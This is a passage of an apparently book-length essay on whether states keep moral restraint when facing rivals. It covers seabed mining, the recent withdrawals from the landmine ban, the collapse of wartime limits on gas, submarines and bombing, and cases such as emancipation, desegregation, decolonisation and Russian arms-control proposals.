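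American fears of dependence on China are reasonable. China refines most of the world's cobalt and much of its nickel, and it has restricted exports of other metals during trade disputes. But when Trump gave his order, no Chinese company was mining the seabed commercially, and China was still working through the Seabed Authority. The United States moved first because it expected to lose from waiting, as states do in the two-state game when they do not trust each other. If the American mines go ahead, China will have a better reason to stop waiting too.

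The economic gain from seabed mining looks modest. Trump administration officials said it could add $300 billion to the American economy over ten years, or about 0.1% of national income a year. Nobody has yet made a profit from it, and some battery makers have moved to designs that use no nickel or cobalt. The US government apparently cared less about the income than about who would control the metals.

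The situation can be different in a country's own waters, where Norway, for example, can delay seabed mining without losing the minerals to anyone else. Its parliament voted in January 2024 to open part of its seabed to exploration. A small left-wing party whose votes the government needed to pass its budget then demanded a delay in licensing as a condition of its support, and a later budget deal postponed the first licences until the end of 2029.

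### Value, rivals and durability

| Resource | Approximate value a year | Could a rival take it? | Did the restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasuní oil | 0.7% of Ecuador's national income | No | Ecuador has barely begun to close the wells |
| New Zealand's offshore oil and gas | 0.1% of national income | No | Seven years |
| Antarctic minerals | Close to nothing in 1991, unknown now | Yes | Since 1991 |
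| Deep-sea metals | 0.1% of US national income, if officials are right | Yes | The United States has refused to take part |

Restraint was weakest in Ecuador and New Zealand, even though no rival could exploit it. Domestic pressure was enough to defeat it, because the losses came every year and the benefits went mostly to people elsewhere or not yet born. A ban on drilling for a country's own oil is also easy to reverse, since a new government can repeal it with a majority in parliament or fail to carry it out.

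Antarctica's ban has lasted longer partly because an Australian government that wanted to mine would need dozens of treaty partners to agree to end it, whereas a New Zealand government that wanted to drill had only to win a vote at home. The Antarctic ban also came before there was a mining industry to oppose it, which made it easier to agree on. But that makes the ban weaker evidence of sacrifice, because nobody had to close a mine or dismiss a worker.

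The seabed was in a similar position until recently, with uncertain profits and no commercial mines. Then the United States began to see the metals there as part of its rivalry with China, and it was free to act because it had never joined the seabed treaty. It has joined the Antarctic treaty, so an American president would find it harder to license mining in Antarctica. But no company is asking to mine there yet, and the ban will be much harder to keep if someone finds a deposit worth mining.

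## What happens to restraint when the threat from a rival grows?

The Antarctic mining ban has never been tested much, because nobody has found anything there worth breaking it for. Limits on weapons are tested whenever a state that accepted them in peacetime begins to fear an attack. If competition overrides restraint, states should abandon these limits as the danger grows. The best recent test is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Several of Russia's neighbours joined it when they felt fairly safe and left after Russia invaded Ukraine.

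### What armies gave up

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it or comes near. Armies use them to slow down infantry, to stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-tank mines, and to hold ground with fewer soldiers. A child can set one off as easily as a soldier can, and many stay live for decades. In 2025 landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, about 84 percent of them civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

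In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. He was avoiding the UN's disarmament talks, where any state could block an agreement. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) notes that they have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. They may keep anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

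Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, but many probably did not think they were losing much. A 1996 International Committee of the Red Cross study of 26 conflicts since 1940 found that the mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. Fifteen retired American generals publicly supported a ban that year. Serving commanders were less willing, and the United States stayed out of the treaty because it wanted mines to defend South Korea.

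Finland and Poland finished destroying their landmines after the threat from Russia had started to grow. Both had taken longer than most states to join the treaty banning the mines. According to *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (Wareham and Lodenius, 2025), they waited until 2012 because they wanted to be confident that their armies had alternatives. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Finland finished destroying its million mines in August 2015, and Poland destroyed slightly more by April 2016.

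### Five of Russia's neighbours leave

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland still belonged to the landmine ban treaty three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 18 March 2025, their defence ministers jointly recommended leaving it. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) quotes the ministers as saying that threats to NATO members near Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also intended to leave.

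The three Baltic states were the first countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, as Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records, and left six months later. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026, according to StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty* (2026), and Poland's on 20 February.

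Lithuania had already left the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Its exit took effect in March 2025, and no country had left that treaty before. Cluster munitions are shells and bombs that scatter many smaller bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then endanger civilians much as mines do.

The invasion alone does not explain why these governments waited until 2025. Liang points out that the ministers' announcement followed hints from the United States that it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies. Russia's neighbours may have felt able to do without mines as long as they trusted that promise. They had also watched Russian minefields slow Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, which probably made them see mines as more useful.

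Poland has the largest plans. It intends to acquire 14.7 million anti-personnel mines (ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona*, 2026), more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed. Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies (The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Finland wants a million mines for about €100 million and hopes to make them at home by 2028 (Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*).

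These governments have not yet given up all restraint. In October 2026 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pushed for the treaty, wrote to world leaders that Poland and Finland could still decide not to produce or use the mines. The following month its annual survey, the Landmine Monitor, reported that Polish production might begin by the end of the year, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Poland's deputy defence minister has said the army would lay mines only "when there is a realistic threat of Russian aggression" (The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning lan mines amid Russia fears*). He added that Poles needed to use their own land, which is a practical reason for waiting rather than a moral one.

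### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine still belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, although its army has used anti-personnel mines since 2022. In November 2024 it received its first shipment of American mines and repeated its promise to destroy its remaining 4.3 million Soviet-era ones.

The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty foresaw that states would most want to leave during a war, so a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is fighting. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members replied that December that the treaty does not allow suspension. According to the Landmine Monitor, Ukraine has continued to use and produce mines, including some that it makes with 3D printers or drops from drones.

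The rule against leaving the mine-ban treaty affected Ukraine's legal position far more than its conduct. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's heavy use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". This is a stronger form of the argument "if we don't, they will", because Russia was already using mines.

The United States has relaxed its restraint too, but without facing any comparable danger. For about twenty years it behaved much like a member of the treaty. It made no new anti-personnel mines, and its forces are known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. President Biden made an exception for Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled the policy that had limited use of the mines to Korea. He let commanders decide where to lay them, as long as the mines deactivate themselves. A new administration with different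 views was enough to end the restraint, just as a new government was enough to end New Zealand's ban on oil exploration.

### Why Norway stayed

The treaty still has 162 members, but most of them have no reason to expect an invasion, so their continued membership is weak evidence of restraint under threat. Norway is more informative because, of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, it is the only one that has not left.

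Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, gave Gwladys Fouche of Reuters two reasons in April 2025 for keeping Norway's commitment to the mine ban. He said that weakening it would erode the stigma against mines and make it easier for armed groups elsewhere to use them, and that Norway's defence would not suffer because it had bought extremely advanced weapons. He also argued in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, and Poland* (2025) that disarmament treaties are "particularly relevant in times of conflict". The five departing states found the treaty too restrictive in such times.

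Barth Eide's first reason is one of principle, but his second means that Norway is not giving up much. Norway's Arctic border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is 1,340 kilometres. Leaving the mine ban would also embarrass Norway more than most countries. Governments adopted the text of the ban in Oslo and later signed the cluster munitions treaty there, and in August 2026 Norway promised another 580 million kroner for clearing mines and helping victims (Permanent Mission of Norway in Geneva's *Norway Strengthens Efforts Against Landmines and Explosives Globally* (2026)). The youth wing of Norway's Conservative Party nevertheless called for withdrawal in November 2025, citing the border with Russia (Unge Høyre's *Norge bør trekke seg fra Ottawakonvensjonen* (2025)).

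Norway shows that a threatening neighbour does not force every state to make the same choice. But Norway was already safer and better armed than the others, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to principle.

### Are the mines worth having?

Wareham and Lodenius argue that the mines add only marginal military advantages, and that governments left the treaty mainly to show that they would do everything possible to defend themselves. They point out that Finland and Poland have spent millions of euros on alternatives. The Finnish company Insta makes a charge that the treaty allows because it explodes only when an operator presses a button. Wareham works for Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign against mines, so she is not neutral. Defence ministries also have an interest in keeping their options open.

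A commentator quoted in The Week's *Why are Finland and other nations leaving the land mine treaty?* says mines and cluster munitions have "proven decisive in Ukraine's defense". This probably overstates their role. Minefields work best when defenders can watch them and fire on anyone trying to clear them, and much of the damage in Ukraine has come from anti-tank mines, which are legal. Anti-personnel mines seem useful but replaceable, at some expense.

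Campaigners make this argument to persuade governments to stay, but it does not help the case for moral restraint. If they are right, five democracies abandoned a humanitarian commitment for a small military gain. A state that will not give up a modest advantage when it feels threatened seems unlikely to give up a major one.

### How gas came back in 1915

Governments have abandoned other limits under greater pressure, including the ban on gas shells they had agreed to at The Hague in 1899. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. Because the gas was not fired in shells, Germany could claim to have kept to the ban's wording.

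The officers involved had scruples about using gas. Berthold von Deimling, whose corps carried out the attack, later wrote that poisoning men like rats had disgusted him, but that a victory which might decide the war mattered more than his feelings. A British corps commander, Charles Fergusson, called gas a cowardly way to fight, but said that the British must copy the Germans if they could not win otherwise. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September.

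Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, stress that nobody knew before the First World War how useful gas would be. Germany was looking for a way to break the deadlock in the trenches, and its chemical industry was much stronger than its enemies', so it could hope for a large gain before they could respond. Gas injured about a million soldiers without winning the war for anyone, which helps explain why armies were less tempted to use it in 1939.

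### Submarines and merchant ships

By long custom, a warship had to see an unarmed merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. This was dangerous for submarines because they had to surface, where even a lightly armed ship could sink them. Germany tried to follow the custom at first, abandoned it in 1915, and mostly returned to it when the United States protested about drowned passengers.

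In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the German naval staff, calculated that unrestricted submarine attacks would sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. The attacks began in February 1917, and the United States entered the war in April. Fear of American intervention had restrained Germany for most of two years, but its leaders accepted that risk once they believed submarines could win the war.

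Governments restated the rules limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships in treaties of 1930 and 1936. Germany accepted the rules, then dropped them in stages, beginning in the autumn of 1939. Unrestricted submarine warfare had been a main reason for the United States to fight Germany in 1917, but on 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US navy ordered its forces to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan".

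American naval planners had prepared the policy of unrestricted submarine warfare before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and they did not wait to see how Japan would treat American merchant ships. Japan, an island country, depended on imported oil and food, while the United States could feed and supply itself, so the Americans had little to fear from retaliation in kind. Their submarines sank more than a thousand Japanese merchant ships. After the war, Admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed the policy in written evidence for the trial of Karl Dönitz, the German submarine commander. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare but did not base his sentence on those violations.

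### Bombing cities

On the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. Lamberth and Scharre say this restraint collapsed in August 1940, when German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler began the Blitz.

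The collapse was less accidental than their account suggests. Germany had bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, and Britain had begun raiding industrial targets in the Ruhr later that May. The mistake over London sped up an escalation that was already under way. But it does show how fragile such a limit is, because the side under attack can't easily tell a navigational error from a deliberate attack.

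### Why some limits held in the same war

The European powers began the Second World War with limits on submarines, bombing and gas, but only the limit on gas lasted. Legro's comparison of the three is especially useful because the same governments were fighting the same enemies throughout, so neither the level of danger nor the character of the regimes can explain the difference.

Legro considers whether the limits with the strongest rules were the ones that lasted. The submarine rules were the most precise, and nearly fifty states had accepted them by 1939. The Geneva Protocol on gas was weaker, and the United States and Japan had not ratified it. No treaty dealt specifically with aerial bombing. If strong rules had protected restraint, states should have shown the most restraint in submarine warfare, but Germany began to relax the submarine rules within weeks of the war's start.

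Legro also tests whether states kept the limits that served them best. In 1940 Britain had a weaker bomber force than Germany and crowded cities within easy reach of German airfields, so it had good reason to avoid a bombing war. But the Royal Air Force had prepared for twenty years to win by bombing the enemy's industry, and it pressed for permission to start. The Royal Navy saw submarines as support for its battle fleet, and it kept to the rules on submarine warfare for longer than the German navy, whose submarine officers had planned to attack merchant shipping. Legro concludes that a limit tended to fail when a service had built its way of fighting around breaking it.

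Military culture is partly another name for military value, since an army that considers gas a nuisance doesn't want it. But Legro adds that the services had formed these opinions before the war and changed them slowly even when circumstances changed quickly. His explanation works less well for Britain after June 1940. France had fallen, the British army had been driven off the continent, and bombing was almost the only way left to attack Germany. A government in that position might have turned to bombers whatever its air force had believed in 1939.

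### What the statistics show

Two statistical studies cover more than the world wars. In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They estimated how many enemy civilians each side killed on purpose, then compared states that had joined the Hague and Geneva conventions with states that had not. Members killed no fewer civilians than non-members. The same was true of members that were democracies, and of wars in which both sides had joined.

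The kind of war mattered much more than treaty membership. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, when fighting guerrillas and when pursuing ambitious aims such as taking territory. Valentino and his colleagues infer that governments attack civilians when they expect it to make the enemy surrender or to damage its war production. But comparing treaty members with non-members can miss the effect of a moral norm that influences both. The older treaties also said little about bombing, so a state could kill many civilians from the air without clearly breaking them.

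In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow scored how well states complied with the laws of war, including those on prisoners, gas, bombing and shipping, in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. A state's compliance rose and fell with its opponent's, and the link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty also complied better than other states. Lamberth and Scharre quote Morrow's conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare," but add that democratic institutions can keep a state complying for a time after its enemy has stopped.

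The two studies seem to disagree about whether treaties matter because they measure different things. Morrow found that states complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with the rules protecting civilians, which are the ones Valentino and his colleagues studied. A likely reason is that a frightened soldier can shoot a civilian without orders, whereas an army uses gas only when its commanders decide to. Crimes by individual soldiers provoke reprisals even when neither government wants them.

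Morrow's evidence for reciprocity also has a weakness. Two armies may both behave badly because they are fighting a desperate war rather than because each is copying the other. He accounts for some differences between wars, but no statistical method can fully separate these explanations.

### Which weapons states agree to limit

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, survey attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties. They attribute success to how desirable and how feasible a limit is. States find a limit desirable when the weapon seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it, each can see whether the others are obeying, and few countries need to agree.

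They think military value is the most important factor in whether states want a limit. They also discuss earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts, who has six factors, and Rebecca Crootof, who has eight. Both scholars think a weapon's effectiveness probably matters most. Although nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical ones, states have accepted a fairly successful ban only on chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are far more useful.

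But in their account, restraint does not depend only on a weapon's military value. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder for them to see, breathe and shoot, so more armies would use gas if usefulness were all that mattered. Restraint is also easier when armies have a substitute. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

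Scharre and Lamberth argue that complete bans on a weapon usually work better than rules about how to use it. A military with submarines has to decide whether attacking each ship is acceptable, a kind of decision it never faces with gas if it has none. This helps explain why the submarine rules failed even though they were precise and everyone understood them. A submarine crew could not obey them and still fight effectively.

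A 2022 paper counted the complete ban on landmines as a success and attributed this partly to the ban's clarity. The first members left the treaty in 2025. A clear rule helps states that want to restrain themselves together, but it could not reassure Finland about Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

The survey relies on subjective judgments of each case, and its criteria come from the same history they are meant to explain. Military value is especially hard to judge fairly because people tend to infer it from the outcome, assuming that a weapon was of little use if the ban on it lasted and irresistible if the ban failed.

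### What helps a limit survive

| Limit | Expected military value | Could the enemy reply in kind? | Easy to obey? | Good substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1914–18 | Unknown, perhaps decisive | Only after some months | Yes, but with a loophole | No | Broken in 1915 |
| Submarine rules, 1939–45 | High | Germany's enemies partly, Japan hardly | No | No | Broken from 1939 |
| City bombing, 1939–45 | High, according to air forces | Yes | No | Few for Britain after June 1940 | Broken by 1940 |
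| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Landmines near Russia, since 2022 | Moderate | Russia already used them | Yes | Partly | Five states left, Norway stayed |

In these cases, the best single predictor that a limit will survive a serious threat is the low military value of what it forbids. Expected value matters more than actual value, since Germany broke limits in 1915 and 1917 for victories it expected but never won. The cases therefore give little reason to hope that states will give up major advantages when they face such a threat.

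Fear of retaliation helps sustain restraint, but it was not enough to protect cities, even though both sides had bombers. It did nothing to preserve the ban on landmines, because the treaty never bound Russia. Russia was the one rival that worried Finland and Poland, so in relation to it they had given up mines unilaterally. Morrow's findings suggest that such restraint seldom lasts in war, and Finland and Poland abandoned it without having been attacked.

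The two-state game shows why a moral objection strong enough to restrain a state in peacetime may fail when the threat from a rival grows. When the rival is already racing, the payoff is 1 for restraint and 2 for racing, so an objection worth more than 1 is enough to keep a state from racing. Suppose a growing threat lowers the payoff for restraint to −1, because falling behind might now mean invasion. The objection must then be worth more than 3, so people can dislike the weapon as much as before and still decide to build it.

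A good substitute, by contrast, makes restraint less dangerous. If moral objections come early enough, they can persuade an army to buy other weapons and train without the forbidden one, so that it needs that weapon less when a threat appears. The stigma against gas seems to have worked partly in this way between the world wars. This worked less well with landmines. Finland spent years looking for alternatives before it joined the mine ban treaty, but its parliament voted to leave even though a Finnish company was selling a legal replacement.

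## Can rivalry itself push a state toward a principled sacrifice?

Finland dropped its ban on landmines because it was afraid of Russia, but fear of a rival can also push a state toward a principled sacrifice. Governments have freed slaves because they needed soldiers, opposed racial segregation because it embarrassed them abroad, and proposed limits on weapons because they could not afford to keep up. In several of these cases, campaigners had been asking for the same thing for years without success.

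Such cases complicate the fourth test, whether principle made the difference. If a government would not have acted without a rival, its motive looks selfish, but principle may have been necessary too, since the government might not have acted if nobody had thought slavery or segregation was wrong. It helps to look at whether the government continued after the rivalry eased, because a government that had only wanted to beat its rival then had no reason to.

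### Freedom for soldiers in Saint-Domingue

Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was France's richest colony. About half a million slaves worked there, and those in the north rebelled in August 1791. The revolutionary government in Paris sent two commissioners, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, who arrived in September 1792 with orders to enforce equal rights for free people of colour. They had no authority to abolish slavery and assured the planters that it would continue.

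In early 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain. Spain, which ruled the other half of the island, recruited many of the rebels, including Toussaint Louverture. Many planters hoped for a British invasion that would save slavery. In June the colony's new governor turned on the commissioners, and they responded by offering freedom to any slaves who would fight for them. On 29 August Sonthonax freed all the slaves in the north, and by the end of October the commissioners had extended emancipation to the whole colony.

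Saylor Academy stresses that Sonthonax acted under the threat of defeat by the British. British troops did not land until September, when they began a five-year occupation of parts of the colony, according to Brown University's *War and Occupation (1793-1798)*. But Sonthonax had good reason to expect them and was already fighting Spain's recruits.

He had also opposed slavery before he needed soldiers. Nesbitt's *Sonthonax’s Proclamation* attributes to him an unsigned article of September 1790 that anticipated the emancipation of 1793. *El caso “Sonthonax”* (2022) reviews the continuing debate among historians over whether he was an abolitionist or simply trying to survive. Both descriptions seem right, since the war gave him a reason to do what he already believed in. History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution* argues that the slaves deserve much of the credit too. Their revolt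 had made slavery unworkable in much of the north, so Sonthonax gave up what France was already losing.

On 4 February 1794 the National Convention, France's parliament, abolished slavery in all French colonies without compensating the owners. The deputies cheered the principle, but Georges Danton also told them that the decree would finish the English. That spring Toussaint Louverture brought his troops over to the French republican army (Pinto Tortosa 2025, *Yo no he venido a Santo Domingo como enemigo*). Emancipation worked very well as a war measure, since his soldiers later helped expel both the Spanish and the British (Aspects of History, *Napoleon’s Brush With ‘Black Spartacus’*).

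France abandoned abolition after making peace with Britain. A truce in October 1801 reopened the Atlantic to French fleets, and Napoleon sent an army to Saint-Domingue that December. In May 1802, two months after the final peace treaty, France passed a law keeping slavery in the colonies that Britain was returning. French forces restored slavery in Guadeloupe the same year. When people in Saint-Domingue heard about this, many concluded they would be next. They fought on until the French army, weakened by yellow fever and a new war with Britain, gave up in late 1803.

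France's commitment lasted eight years, so it clearly fails the fifth test. Haitians stayed free because they had an army, which France had helped to build when it needed them to fight its rivals.

### Lincoln's war measure

President Abraham Lincoln also freed slaves during a war he might have lost. In September 1862 he announced that he would free the slaves in any area still in rebellion on 1 January 1863, and on that day he issued the Emancipation Proclamation. In it he called emancipation both "an act of justice" and a military necessity.

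The Emancipation Proclamation required little sacrifice from the Union. It exempted the four slave states that had never left the Union, so almost the entire loss fell on the Confederacy. The Union gained about 180,000 black soldiers, most of them former slaves.

Lincoln also hoped the Emancipation Proclamation would keep Britain from recognising the Confederacy. When he announced it, the British government was considering an offer to mediate, and it continued to discuss the idea afterwards. Some British politicians feared that Lincoln was trying to start a slave uprising, which seemed to them another reason to stop the war. The cabinet rejected mediation that November largely because it did not want a war with the United States and could not tell who was winning. Popular accounts often credit the proclamation instead, on the grounds that Britain could not side with slaveholders against a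 government that was freeing slaves. The proclamation had more effect in the following months, when large public meetings in British cities supported the Union. Britain's long campaign against slavery had created a public that Lincoln could appeal to and that would punish its own government for helping the Confederacy.

The better evidence of principle comes from the summer of 1864, when the war was going badly and Lincoln expected to lose reelection. Some members of his party urged him to offer the Confederacy peace without insisting on abolition. He refused, telling visitors that he would deserve to be damned if he returned black soldiers to slavery. He also told them that he could not win the war without those soldiers, so principle and military need are again hard to separate.

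The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country, is easier to judge. The states ratified it in December 1865, months after the Confederate armies had surrendered, when the United States no longer needed soldiers or had to worry about Britain recognizing the Confederacy. It freed the remaining slaves in Kentucky and Delaware, which had stayed in the Union, without paying their owners. The country's commitment to black people's other rights was much weaker, and by the end of the century the southern states had taken most of those rights away.

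### Segregation and the Cold War

In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The legal historian Mary Dudziak showed that the ruling, which Americans usually describe as a story about justice, was also part of the Cold War. The Justice Department had supported the black families in a December 1952 brief. Dudziak (2004), in *Brown as a Cold War Case*, points out that the only reason the department gave the court for taking part was that segregation damaged foreign relations. The department wrote that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills".

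Officials had been collecting evidence of this damage for years. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) describes how a conference in Biloxi, Mississippi, segregated a visiting Haitian minister in 1947, and a newspaper in Haiti asked whether serious people could still speak of American democracy. A Dutch official told the American embassy that criticism of American racial attitudes was the most effective anti-American propaganda in Europe, and even more effective in Asia. In a 1946 letter, Dean Acheson, then acting Secretary of State, wrote that it was often nearly impossible to answer foreign critics satisfactorily. The Justice Department quoted the letter in cases about housing and railway dining cars before it took up school segregation.

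Dudziak rejects the possibility that the lawyers simply opposed segregation and used whatever argument might work. Her evidence is State Department files, which show that diplomats also worried about the problem in private. She does not claim that foreign policy was the only motive. President Truman seems to have believed in equal rights, and he also wanted black Americans' votes. She also does not claim to know how the Cold War influenced the judges.

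Within an hour of the government's victory, its foreign broadcasting service, the Voice of America, was sending the news to Eastern Europe. The Soviet newspaper Izvestia noted that the court had put off the question of enforcement, and called the ruling a gesture "intended for export". This was propaganda, but it was partly true. A second ruling in 1955 set no deadline for desegregation, and by early 1964 only about one black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Dudziak observes that if the United States mainly needed a symbol to improve its image, slow desegregation was compatible with that need.

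The Cold War also gave people a reason to oppose civil rights. Herman Talmadge, the governor of Georgia, complained that the country was shaping its policy to please communists, and other segregationists called integration itself a communist plot. In 1951 William Patterson, a black activist, gave the United Nations a petition accusing the United States of genocide. The government took his passport, since silencing people who told foreigners the truth was one way to improve its reputation.

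Even so, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which had brought the *Brown* case, used the rivalry skilfully. Dudziak reports that its leader, Walter White, wrote to American ambassadors in at least thirteen countries to ask how people there had reacted to the ruling. Their replies helped him argue that civil rights served the national interest and defend his organisation against claims that it was subversive.

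Ending segregation was right, but it was not a sacrifice in the sense used here. It strengthened the United States' position against the Soviet Union, and the country as a whole lost nothing of value. No American government has tried to bring back legal segregation since the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The end of the colonial empires

Colonies seem more like something a great power would hate to lose. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal gave up nearly all of theirs between 1945 and 1975. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they opposed colonial rule, and each wanted the new states on its side.

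The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev went to the United Nations in 1960 to demand an immediate end to colonial rule. African and Asian governments wrote their own version of the declaration, which the General Assembly passed that December by 89 votes to none. The United States, Britain and France abstained.

Rivalry between the superpowers helped to end some empires and prolonged others. American pressure on colonial powers depended heavily on who would take over. In 1949 the United States threatened to withhold aid from the Netherlands unless it left Indonesia, after Indonesian nationalists had shown they would suppress communists. But the United States paid for most of France's war in Indochina, where the leading nationalists were communists. In the early 1960s it softened its criticism of Portugal, partly because it wanted to keep an air base in the Azores.

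The simplest explanation for European withdrawal is that the colonies were no longer worth keeping. President Charles de Gaulle told reporters in 1961 that decolonisation was in France's interest and was therefore its policy. By then France had been fighting in Algeria for nearly seven years, and Britain had fought rebels in Malaya and Kenya. If the colonies had become a burden, these governments were not giving up an advantage.

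Neta Crawford, in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), accepts that costs mattered but denies that they are enough to explain decolonization. Empires had often put down expensive revolts before, and some had kept colonies that made no money. She traces a long series of moral arguments, first against slavery, then forced labour, and finally foreign rule itself. By the 1950s a colonial government had to justify its presence, which few people would have asked of it in 1880. This change partly caused the expense, because people who think foreign rule is illegitimate are more willing to resist it, and voters at home are less willing to pay for it.

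Portugal gives her argument some support. It was the poorest of these countries and spent a large part of its budget on its African wars, so if cost alone had decided the matter, it should have been among the first to leave. Instead it kept its colonies longest, until army officers overthrew its dictatorship in 1974. But the officers were also tired of the wars, and a dictatorship can ignore expense as easily as moral criticism.

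Decolonisation was not reversed when the Cold War ended. More than a hundred former colonies are now members of the United Nations, and they have strong reason to defend the principle behind their independence.

### Russia and the exploding bullet

A state that expects to lose an arms race has a selfish reason to propose ending it. If the sceptics are right, Russia twice made such a proposal for that reason in the nineteenth century.

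In 1863 the Russian army invented a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, intending to use it to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that would also explode in a human body, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. Russia then invited other governments to ban such bullets. In December 1868 they agreed to give up exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, in the first formal treaty against a particular weapon. They said they had fixed the point where "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity" (ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*).

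Russia gave up little, even though it had the bullet and its rivals might not have. Other countries could have copied the bullet easily, and it offered little in battle because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action. Governments also protected the weapons they valued. A newspaper report from that year, in the Papers Past archive, warned that Russia's proposal would rule out Austrian, British and French artillery shells, and the 400-gram limit spared them. The ban applied only to wars between its members, so Britain could still use such bullets in its colonies.

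The second occasion, in 1898, is less flattering to Russia. Its war minister learned that Austria-Hungary planned to buy quick-firing field guns. Russia had just paid for new rifles and could hardly afford the guns as well, so he suggested that both countries agree not to buy them. The finance minister thought this would reveal how poor Russia was. The Tsar instead invited all the major powers to discuss limiting their arms, and spoke of peace and the burden of arms on their peoples.

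Other governments distrusted Russia's motive. At the conference in The Hague in 1899, Germany rejected a limit on armaments, and the delegates settled for smaller measures, including the ban on gas shells that Germany sidestepped in 1915. Russia bought its new guns after all. But peace campaigners across Europe had believed the Tsar, and their petitions made it awkward for governments to leave without an agreement. The delegates also agreed on rules for land warfare and set up a permanent court of arbitration, neither of which Russia had needed for its original purpose.

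### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons. The halt began on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*). He had promised to stop only until the new year, or longer if the United States joined him, but he extended the halt repeatedly. It lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) gives the fullest recent account.

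President Ronald Reagan's government had several reasons for refusing to join:

- American officials remembered that the Soviet Union had begun a similar halt in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later.
- Some believed that it had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the new halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished theirs and that the United States would be unable to catch up.
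- The United States was in the middle of modernising its nuclear forces, while Soviet modernisation had slowed.
- Some officials thought Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles.

Gorbachev also announced the halt in public a day after telling Reagan privately, which made it look like a publicity stunt. In December he offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States stopped testing too, and Time reported that the offer got the government's attention. But Reagan decided that month that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

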